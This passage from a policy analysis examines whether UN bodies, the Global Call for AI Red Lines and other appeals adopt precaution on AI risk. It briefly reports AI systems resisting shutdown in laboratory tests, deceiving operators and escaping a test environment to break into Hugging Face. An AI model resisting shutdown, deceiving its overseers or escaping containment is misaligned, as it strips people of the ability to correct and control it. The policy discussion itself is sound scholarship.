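Climate policy, which the Advisory Body took as its model, shows that governments can study a risk and accept precaution at the same time. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. Two years later governments wrote precaution into the climate convention, and only in 1995 did the IPCC conclude that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. They had agreed on the rule before scientists had settled the central question. (Emissions went on rising for decades, so the clause did not achieve much by itself.)

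Learning first can count as precaution if some protection is in place in the meantime, or if governments agree in advance on the finding that would make them act. The Advisory Body's plan has neither at the global level. "More acute" is not a threshold anyone could measure, and the experts do not say who would decide when the world has reached it. Some of the companies at the Seoul summit promised more on this point by agreeing to define the risks that would make them stop.

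The best defence of the plan is that most of the world had no part in existing talks on AI. Rules made by a few governments would have had little authority elsewhere, and a weak agency might have reassured people without making them safer. The experts also expected national and regional regulators to continue their own work. These are reasonable grounds for starting with a panel and a dialogue, but they do not explain why the plan has no trigger for going further.

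### From the report to the General Assembly

Governments took up the two main proposals within days. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline by the UN AI Advisory Body. In it, they promised to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Compact's chapter on AI discusses risk and human oversight but does not mention precaution. It also sets no prohibitions and creates no agency.

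The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. It limited their activities to "the non-military domain", a narrower field than the Advisory Body had covered. The Advisory Body's firmest red line, on autonomous targeting, is therefore outside the remit of the institutions that grew out of its report. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate disarmament talks, where "precaution" usually has its older, military meaning.

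The Panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025.

### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The body of the report contains neither "precaution" nor "red line". As with the International AI Safety Report, the most likely reason is the mandate, which requires the Panel's work to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Nothing suggests that members proposed either term and then removed it.

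The Panel does describe the conditions in which precaution applies. It finds that policymakers face the evidence dilemma because the proof they need may arrive too late to be useful. In a short passage headed "Acting under uncertainty", it accepts that governments always act on incomplete knowledge but argues that AI is different, partly because "mistakes are not always reversible". One of its examples is a powerful model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download. The developer cannot take such a model back if it turns out to be dangerous.

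The Panel is also more worried about loss of control than the experts in the 2024 poll were. It warns that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous ones. In laboratory tests, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The comparison is loose because the poll and the report covered different questions. Still, a risk near the bottom of the 2024 list was a main finding two years later, which is an argument against waiting until most experts are worried.

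In places the Panel goes beyond describing evidence. It wants standards for testing AI agents to develop "alongside deployment rather than after it", and it calls for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting that take account of who controls an AI agent. The stated aim is that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm", but the Panel does not propose a ban or explain how anyone would recognise such a system in advance. Taken alone, the wording of that aim is a very strong form of precaution, though it does not use the term, because a mere potential for catastrophe would be enough to stop a project.

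The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also notes that medicines and aircraft undergo rigorous independent assessment, whereas assurance of safety for the most advanced AI depends largely on "developer goodwill". Drug companies generally have to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it, so a similar system for AI would put the burden of proof on developers, though the Panel only implies this.

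It does not support every restriction. It argues that denying minors all access to generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would do nothing for adults. It favours legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. The European Commission expects this kind of weighing before a precautionary measure.

UN officials presented the same findings in different ways. A United Nations press release stressed that governments were making decisions "under great uncertainty". At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). His first remark is compatible with precaution, but his second is an argument for prevention because it treats the dangers as known. That argument suits the harms the Panel documents, such as sexual deepfakes, but not the possibility of an AI-assisted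 pandemic, which the Panel calls "poorly understood".

### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presented its report. Preparations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. The programme had four themes: opportunities and implications, the divide between countries with and without AI, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights. The third theme could include discussion of precaution or red lines, but no theme title uses either term.

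Given its purpose, the Dialogue is unlikely to produce a firm rule on either. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the founding text, which describes a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices, so that AI can contribute to development and help close digital divides. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports that the Panel's warning about safeguards falling behind AI's capabilities was presented to the Dialogue as evidence governments could use to make policy.

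The gap between meetings is also a problem. The Advisory Body wanted two meetings a year, but the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. That is ten months after the first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become about three to six times longer between the two meetings.

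A box on farming in the Panel's report describes a better way to act on incomplete evidence. Aid agencies in 12 countries have used early warnings of drought or crop failure to trigger help before families run out of food. An official decides in advance which forecast will release the money, so nobody has to wait for proof of a famine. The Dialogue has no comparable arrangement for AI.

### The 2021 call for a moratorium

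The UN's human rights office had asked for much stronger measures before any of these bodies existed. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, published a report on privacy in the digital age. She called on states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law, and to impose a moratorium on the sale and use of other systems that put rights at high risk until adequate safeguards were in place. She also called for a separate moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live face recognition, at least until the authorities could demonstrate that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

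These recommendations rest on states' existing duties under human rights law and do not invoke the precautionary principle. That law requires a state that interferes with someone's privacy to show that the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Because the state already bears the burden of proof, Bachelet did not need an environmental principle to shift it and could rely on treaties that most states have ratified.

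Part of the call is still precautionary in substance. Suppose that police want to scan 100,000 people a day at a railway station. If tests show that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day, and stopping it is prevention. But the moratorium also applies if nobody has measured the error rate. In that case the cameras stay off until the police have produced the evidence, which is the strong version of precaution, although the call does not name it.

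The rights argument works best where a government or company does something to identifiable people. It is harder to use against a laboratory that trains a model that may be impossible to control. States have a duty to protect life, but a court would want to know whose life is in danger and how. The precautionary principle is meant for threats that are still this vague, which is one reason to want it in addition to human rights law.

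### The wording that governments accepted

Some of Bachelet's ideas appear in resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed and the General Assembly unanimously adopted in March 2024. The resolution, the Assembly's first on AI in general, calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

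The resolution seems fairly clearly to draw on the 2021 report, because it covers the same two groups of systems. But governments dropped the moratorium and the demand that authorities first demonstrate compliance. The word "undue" also lets each state decide how much risk is too much. Even so, the sentence calls for governments to stop using certain systems because of a risk, before any violation has occurred, and no state voted against it. A second resolution that July, proposed by China, dealt with helping developing countries build their own AI capacity and also passed without a vote.

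The American position then changed with the administration. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting to the UN's authority over AI, regardless of what its rules might say. The day before, President Trump had proposed in the General Assembly using AI to verify compliance with the treaty against biological weapons, so the United States was evidently still willing to cooperate on a specific, well-recognised danger.

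Other governments defended a role for the UN. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, called it the legitimate and inclusive forum for building consensus on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, wanted an open and non-discriminatory environment for technology and criticised unilateralism and protectionism. Both positions concern who should take part in decisions and on what terms, and neither commits a government to acting on unproven harms.

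Guterres seems to have understood that the new institutions had to be described in reassuring terms. When he presented the Panel's members, he called its work "an accelerator for solutions". Digital Watch, which reported the speech, took him to mean that science would not slow progress.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach by the UN, although the Panel had no power to regulate, no military remit and no mandate to recommend policy. Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and came from outside the UN.

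## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The appeal, an eight-sentence open letter, went further than anything governments had agreed there. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, defines these as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

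Three non-profit organisations started the Global Call for AI Red Lines: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By July 2026 the campaign counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

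AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* reported that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is one of the signatories. None of these companies signed as an organisation, but one Chinese developer did: Z.ai, which joined the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The heads of state and government who signed had all left office, so the letter commits no country to anything and has even less formal authority than a summit declaration.

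### The eight sentences

The signatories open with a moral appeal based on what is at stake, contrasting AI's "immense potential" with the "unprecedented dangers" of its current course. If the dangers are unprecedented, there are no past cases from which to calculate their probability. This matters for precaution, though the signatories do not spell it out.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines says in its second sentence that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and escalate risks ranging from engineered pandemics and disinformation to mass unemployment and human rights violations. "Could" expresses uncertainty, but the risks are not equally uncertain. Disinformation already exists and researchers can study it, so a rule against it would be prevention rather than precaution, while a pandemic engineered with AI's help is still a possibility that scientists argue about. The sentence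 also sets no threshold of severity like the one in the Rio Declaration. Mass unemployment is a grave harm, but countries have recovered from it before, and it is hard to imagine what a red line against it would prohibit.

In the third sentence, the signatories offer as evidence that some advanced systems have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", yet people keep giving them more freedom to act. A lawyer could present this as the "plausible indications" of risk that the Law of the Sea tribunal looked for in 2011. The signatories don't make that argument or give examples of the behavior.

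The Global Call for AI Red Lines then states that many experts warn that without checks it will become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years". "Many" is accurate but doesn't indicate how many experts disagree. Experts in the UN advisers' 2024 poll ranked this kind of risk near the bottom.

The fifth sentence is the most precautionary: governments "must act decisively before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rejects uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The signatories reject any excuse, because a government that waits may lose the ability to act. They are as worried about losing that opportunity irreversibly as they are about irreversible damage. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes the same worry in its evidence dilemma, but pairs it with the danger of acting too early. The report's chair,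 Yoshua Bengio, signed the call, which does not mention that second danger.

The Global Call says in its sixth sentence that an agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines is necessary for preventing "universally unacceptable risks". The second phrase assumes agreement on which risks are unacceptable, which negotiators would have to settle. The seventh sentence calls for red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments" and hold all advanced AI providers to "shared thresholds". Only this sentence appeals to existing rules, and it does so without naming any.

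In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers explained why thresholds should be shared. The companies in Seoul had promised to define intolerable risks, but nothing stopped a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one. The organisers feared a race to the bottom in which careful companies would lose.

The last sentence contains the demand, an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

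The word "precaution" does not appear in the letter or in the questions and answers that accompanied it on the website in July 2026. The letter cites no law and does not assign the burden of proof. It admits uncertainty in two places but still demands prohibitions, so it combines a moral appeal with precautionary reasoning that it does not name. The closest match to the Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible damage" is in a launch statement by one signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which refers to "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". The resemblance may be accidental, since a diplomat could easily use those adjectives without thinking of Rio.

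### From "political agreement" to "agreement"

The word "political" seems to have been dropped from the English version of the demand. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article promoting the call on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes the goal as an "international political agreement". The French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, still asked for an "accord politique international" in July 2026. But a February 2026 copy of the English letter, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks for an "international agreement".

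Governments usually call an agreement "political" to signal that it is not legally binding. "International agreement" can cover a treaty, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses that term in its definition of one. The English demand omits "political" and so leaves room for a binding treaty, while a French reader would reasonably expect something softer.

The organisers may not have intended a change of substance. In their launch-day press release, they already used "international agreement" and also warned of what would happen "without binding international rules". They may have treated the two phrases as equivalent and tidied the English later. The French differs in other small ways. It says the red lines should strengthen existing *legal* frameworks, where the English says they should "enforce" frameworks. It also describes the risks as *judged* universally unacceptable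 ("jugés universellement inacceptables"), which is a more careful claim.

The campaign's list of next steps is more modest than either version of the letter. The campaign suggests that by the end of 2026, the General Assembly could take up a resolution "noting and welcoming" red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement that launches treaty talks. Governments would then just be starting to negotiate by December 2026, the letter's deadline for having enforcement in place.

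### What the red lines might prohibit

The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. It does not endorse any specific red line, but it gives ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about what AI systems do. The examples require very different amounts of evidence before a prohibition applies.

| Example | What it would prohibit | What someone has to establish first |
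|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | nothing about the system; the rule covers all of them |
| Large-scale persuasion | deploying systems that outdo human experts and manipulate whole populations | that the system "demonstrably" has this ability and that someone is using it this way |
| Weapons of mass destruction | deploying systems that facilitate their development | that the system gives such help |
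| Self-replication | developing or deploying systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | that the system has the ability |
| Termination | developing systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control | that shutdown might fail |

The example on persuasion is hardly precautionary. The word "demonstrably" leaves the burden of proof with those who fear harm, and the prohibition applies only once someone is already manipulating people on a large scale. The last two examples are much stricter because a system's abilities are enough to trigger them, even if no one has been hurt. The termination rule also covers development, so it could stop a project before the system exists.

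These strict examples are also the hardest to define. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a ban on self-replication might cover evolutionary algorithms, which are harmless, long-established programs in which candidate solutions copy themselves with small changes. Others replied that copying inside a contained program is quite different from spreading across the internet. The campaign surely means the latter, but the treaty text would have to make that explicit.

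Another commenter pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code and train new models, and asked whether a person who simply approves each step would satisfy the rule. It seems so under the campaign's wording, and the rule is therefore weaker than it appears, because the example on self-replication prohibits self-improvement only "without explicit human authorization".

Company policies are conditional in the same way as the Seoul thresholds, but the campaign presents them as red lines already in operation. It quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

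### Treaties as precedents

The campaign lists treaties to show that governments can agree on such limits. At the launch it named the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, and the High Seas Treaty. By July 2026 it had added the Chemical Weapons Convention, the ban on anti-personnel mines, and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

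The arms treaties are precedents for cooperation between rivals, but they have little to do with precaution, because governments knew what nuclear and chemical weapons did to people. One of the call's supporters wrote on LessWrong that the need for the weapons treaties was obvious because there were "real examples of their risks available for all to see", and worried that policymakers might not recognise the threat from AI until it had caused a catastrophe.

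The Biological Weapons Convention is also an awkward choice, because it has no verification system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. When a reader objected, an organiser answered that the team knew this history and had written "enforcement" and verification into the call because of it, and offered to look into adding a caveat to the website. The July 2026 version has no caveat, but it does include the Chemical Weapons Convention, a much better model for what the call demands. That convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

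The cloning declaration is the closest match to a red line on an ability nobody has yet demonstrated, since no one had cloned a human being when the General Assembly adopted it. The campaign cites it as an example of "binding rules", but it is a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, after governments had failed to agree on a treaty. It also rests on human dignity, and a person who thinks cloning violates that dignity does not need to know whether it is safe. The declaration therefore avoids the problem of uncertain harm, much as UNESCO's ban on social scoring does.

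The two environmental treaties are different because both refer to precaution, which the call does not name. In the preamble to the Montreal Protocol, governments say they are determined to protect the ozone layer by taking "precautionary measures" against the substances that deplete it. They signed it in September 1987, when scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The High Seas Treaty goes further and names the precautionary principle or approach as a guide for its parties. Three days before the call's launch, the treaty received the last ratification it needed to enter into force.

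The campaign uses neither passage. It cites the two treaties only as evidence that agreement is possible, crediting the Montreal Protocol with averting a catastrophe and calling the High Seas Treaty "a sign of optimism for international diplomacy". An organiser who wanted a legal basis for acting on uncertain harm could have quoted both passages, though they would apply to AI only by analogy.

A critic of red lines could also cite the Montreal Protocol as a case for starting with limits that states can tighten, rather than bans. Its 1987 text froze production of the main ozone-depleting gases and then required a cut of half by the end of the century. Governments agreed to phase the gases out completely only in 1990, when the science was firmer. The campaign could answer that ozone recovers when the emissions stop, while a system that has copied itself onto thousands of computers might be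 harder to withdraw.

### The other authorities it cites

The campaign also lists existing rules on AI to show that governments would not be starting from nothing. From UNESCO's Recommendation, it cites paragraph 26, a passage that bans social scoring and mass surveillance and has little to do with uncertainty. It does not cite paragraph 86, which names the precautionary principle, a legal term the campaign could have used. The omission is understandable, because the campaign was looking for prohibitions and paragraph 86 is about AI systems that use a lot of energy.

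Some of the citations overstate their sources. The campaign says that UNESCO's members "explicitly" called for prohibition, but the Recommendation uses the weaker phrase "should not be used". The article on the OECD's site describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights, but the treaty only requires governments to assess whether they need one. Both errors are small, but other negotiators would correct a diplomat who repeated them.

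In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders reached an understanding that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. This is better evidence, though the understanding is narrow and both governments had an obvious interest in it. The campaign also reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. This is stronger evidence than a published policy because the company kept to its own limits when it might lose money. It does not show that other companies would do the same, and the organisers issued the call because they doubt it.

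### Are bans on unseen abilities premature?

Opponents of AI regulation often describe the gravest dangers as speculative, as Michael Kratsios did in New Delhi. Their argument against red lines is that governments should not prohibit abilities that nobody has observed. Governments would have to define the prohibited ability without an example, and they would probably get it wrong. A ban on self-improving systems written in 2026 might stop a program that makes medical scanners more accurate overnight and miss whatever turns out to be dangerous in 2030. Treaties are slow to change, so the mistake would last. If the danger never arose, people would have given up the benefits for nothing.

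The worry about lost benefits came up at the UN in the week of the launch. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes a panel at which Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the call's two lead organisers, asked whether red lines would "stop innovation". The physicist Anthony Aguirre answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and pointed to how countries had cooperated to prevent the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. Kratsios later drew the opposite lesson from the same history, because he was thinking of nuclear power and Aguirre of disaster. Both lessons are sound, and a good red line would have to prohibit AI's equivalent of the bomb while allowing its equivalent of the reactor. Aguirre's answer does not include a way to do that for an AI capability that has only been forecast.

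The campaign argues on its website that risks "once seen as speculative are already emerging", citing research on biological misuse, deceptive behaviour and models that resist control. It also says that leading companies rate the biological risk of their own newest models as medium to high. It cites a forecast that AI systems could be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

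This reply has the advantage of not depending on a special legal principle, so even a government that rejects precaution altogether can act on a danger that has begun to appear. Events since the launch have mostly strengthened the reply. One of CeSIA's French newsletters, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts"), opened with news that an AI system had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

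The weakness of the campaign's reply is that it accepts its opponents' standard. If a risk deserves action because it is emerging, a risk that has not emerged can wait, yet the risks the signatories fear most may give little warning. A LessWrong commenter argued that if AI improved very suddenly, there would be "little direct evidence before it happens". The reply also ties the case for red lines to particular findings and dates. Sceptics can always ask for another experiment, and the earliest date in the replication forecast has passed.

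A precautionary reply would need less evidence. Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model copied itself to an outside computer in 4 of 50 attempts, on a network whose defences the engineers had switched off. The campaign would say that self-replication is emerging, and a sceptic would answer that real networks have defences. Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, this disagreement would be no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, because the result is a plausible indication of a harm that might be irreversible.

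That reply has two problems. First, the rule is itself disputed, above all by the United States, so an argument about the experiment would turn into an argument about international law. Second, the weak version would support stronger network defences or a delay in release, but not a red line. The campaign would need the strong version to justify a prohibition.

In a statement for the launch, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave something close to a precautionary reply: "With AI, we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". This is a reason to treat AI differently from scanners or antibiotics, where people learned a great deal from what went wrong. The argument works only for dangers that are both irreversible and very large, so it supports a short list of red lines and does not apply to disinformation or jobs. A shorter list of risks would have made the letter easier to defend against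 the charge of prematurity.

### Proof of safety in advance

The article on the OECD's site goes well beyond the letter, proposing what amounts to the strong version of precaution without using that name. Policymakers and experts would first define each red line precisely enough to test. They would identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. After that, "the burden shifts to developers to prove their systems meet safety requirements", and those who fail "must go back to the drawing board".

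The article asks whether developers of today's large language models could prove that their systems will not cross a red line, and answers that "probably they cannot". Nobody can trace in detail why such a model produces a given output, and people keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. Finding no violation in a million ordinary conversations is weak evidence that a determined attacker will find none. If regulators applied the requirement strictly, they might have to keep most current models off the market until someone invented a different way to build them. The article accepts this, arguing that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs and not on what developers can manage.

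Its model is nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a plant. CeSIA's newsletter also uses aircraft as a model. Under the European standard for large aeroplanes, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight, a limit equivalent to about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

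The risks of AI are harder to measure than those of aviation. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates because they have tested the parts and have decades of accident records. Their standard is very strict prevention of a known kind of danger. No one has comparable figures for how often an AI system will deceive its operators, so the same demand applied to AI requires proof of something that nobody yet knows how to measure. That is a much heavier demand than the aviation standard, though it may still be right for the most dangerous abilities.

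Red lines are also hard to define. For a red line against power-seeking by AI systems, the article suggests prohibiting actions that leave the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That might include installing a faster database at a user's request. The article says the distinction is difficult and proposes a list of special cases. Self-replication is easier to define, according to the article, because copying is an identifiable act.

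### Why the call does not mention precaution

The organisers have explained one omission. Some readers on LessWrong were disappointed that the letter does not refer to human extinction, and an organiser replied that the team had hesitated over the word and that the decision was deliberate. Putting extinction at the centre "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The team chose "meaningful human control" because losing it would come before most of the worst outcomes, and because early conversations with signatories suggested that policymakers found it more concrete. This is deliberate avoidance in the full sense, with a drafter's own statement as evidence. (The article on the OECD's site does use the word "extinction", but it did not need a former president's signature.)

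The organisers are not known to have made a similar statement about "precaution", though the same reasoning could have applied. They wanted the broadest coalition they could get, and a term that American officials associate with European over-regulation might have deterred some signatories from Silicon Valley. This is a guess. The organisers discussed "extinction" openly when people asked about it, but nobody in that discussion asked about precaution.

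It is a little surprising that an organisation based in Paris did not use the word "precaution", even in the French version of the call. France has had the precautionary principle in its constitution since 2005, through the environmental charter, and French politicians regularly argue about it. But the charter concerns damage to the environment, and a French lawyer may think the principle belongs to that field.

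The organisers' other writings suggest a simpler explanation, that they think in terms of other fields. Their newsletter uses an analogy with aviation. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* draws on the financial crisis. Supervisors took part in a voluntary programme with no power to compel changes, and rating agencies took fees from the firms whose financial products they rated. These flaws were visible before the crash, but no one corrected them. CeSIA concludes that binding commitments should replace voluntary ones. This argument rests on known defects in oversight, so it does not need a rule about scientific uncertainty.

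### What became of the deadline

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the call demanded. Most of the steps the campaign had set out for the year had produced no progress.

| Step the campaign proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February: states endorse first red lines | the declaration mentions neither risk nor prohibitions |
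| UN scientific panel: a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | the panel's first report, in July, does not use the term |
| Geneva Dialogue, July: an outcome document that lists red lines | none of the four themes was about red lines |
| End of 2026: a General Assembly resolution, or a statement by willing states that launches treaty talks | a joint statement in September that asks for testing and thresholds but opens no talks |

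Within six months of its launch, the campaign had held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. It reports that the same six dangers came up "independently" at each workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from six unconnected meetings would be, because the same organisers ran the workshops. The campaign also counts Vice President Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

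In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

The closest the call has come to a result was on 22 September, exactly a year after its launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The campaign had hoped for a coalition of willing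 states like this one, but the group lacks the countries where most leading developers are based. The leaders' plan also responds to a crossed threshold with a meeting of states rather than the prohibition the call seeks.

The campaigners responded within two days. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalls that the Global Call had asked for red lines by the end of the year, welcomes the leaders' statement, and urges all governments to "open negotiations" on international thresholds "now". In September 2025 they had wanted a finished agreement by this point, so the new request quietly concedes that the deadline would pass. (They count more than 27 heads of state and government behind the leaders' statement. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and others may have joined after publication.)

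The new statement is narrower and more precise than the call. The limit the campaigners now want most is on recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems that build better AI systems. They want governments to limit it "until it can be done safely", and an independent authority to require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when they use them only in-house. This puts the burden of proof, which the 2025 letter left open, on the developers. The limit is now a moratorium that ends when someone shows the work is safe, so it no longer fits the campaign's own definition of a red line. It closely fits the strong version of precaution, though the word "precaution" is again absent.

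Companies and governments continued to prefer voluntary promises. At the end of September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 9 November, President Macron hosted the signing of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on the evaluation and risk management of frontier models. It credits several earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Seoul commitments and the September statement by the 21 countries, but not the Global Call.

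Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, which partly meets the campaign's example red line on termination. They did not accept any common limit on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

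Two weeks later, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline would fall in November 2027, almost eleven months after the one in the call.

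## Other public appeals and the dispute over naming precaution

In October 2025, a month after the launch of the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The appeal has more than 70,000 signatures. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the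 first signatories.

### A prohibition until scientists agree

The Statement nearly reverses Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. The Statement makes a lack of scientific consensus a reason to postpone the technology. The prohibition stays in place for as long as scientists disagree, so nobody has to show that superintelligence is dangerous. The burden of proof falls instead on whoever wants to build it, in practice the AI companies.

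This is the strong version of precaution, though the signatories do not use the word. It is even stricter than the World Charter for Nature, because a company would have to persuade scientists generally, including its critics.

The Statement's condition about public support is about consent and has little to do with uncertainty. The public could still refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe.

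Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, told the organisers that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is a reasonable distinction, since drug law works in much the same way and is not considered a ban on medicine. But a drug company knows which trials to run and which agency will review the results, whereas the Statement names no agency or test and does not say how broad a "broad" consensus must be. As long as nobody knows how to meet the safety condition, the requirement amounts to a ban. The scope of the prohibition is also a little unclear, because the press release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all".

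Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also prefers the comparison with medicines. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he complained that there was "nothing like the FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, replied that none of the leading companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. Ball may be right, but a company would have to notice the danger before it could withhold the model, and the Statement covers development as well as release.

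The organisers' poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper on moratoria, adds that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. Tegmark's summary, that "95%" do not want a race to superintelligence, overstates the result. The figure seems to cover everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, and so presumably includes people who want light rules or have no opinion.

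The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was the Statement's forerunner. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for confidence in the safety of such systems to be "well justified". No pause followed. The 2025 Statement replaced the fixed term with conditions, so that the restriction would not expire while doubt about safety remained.

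### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

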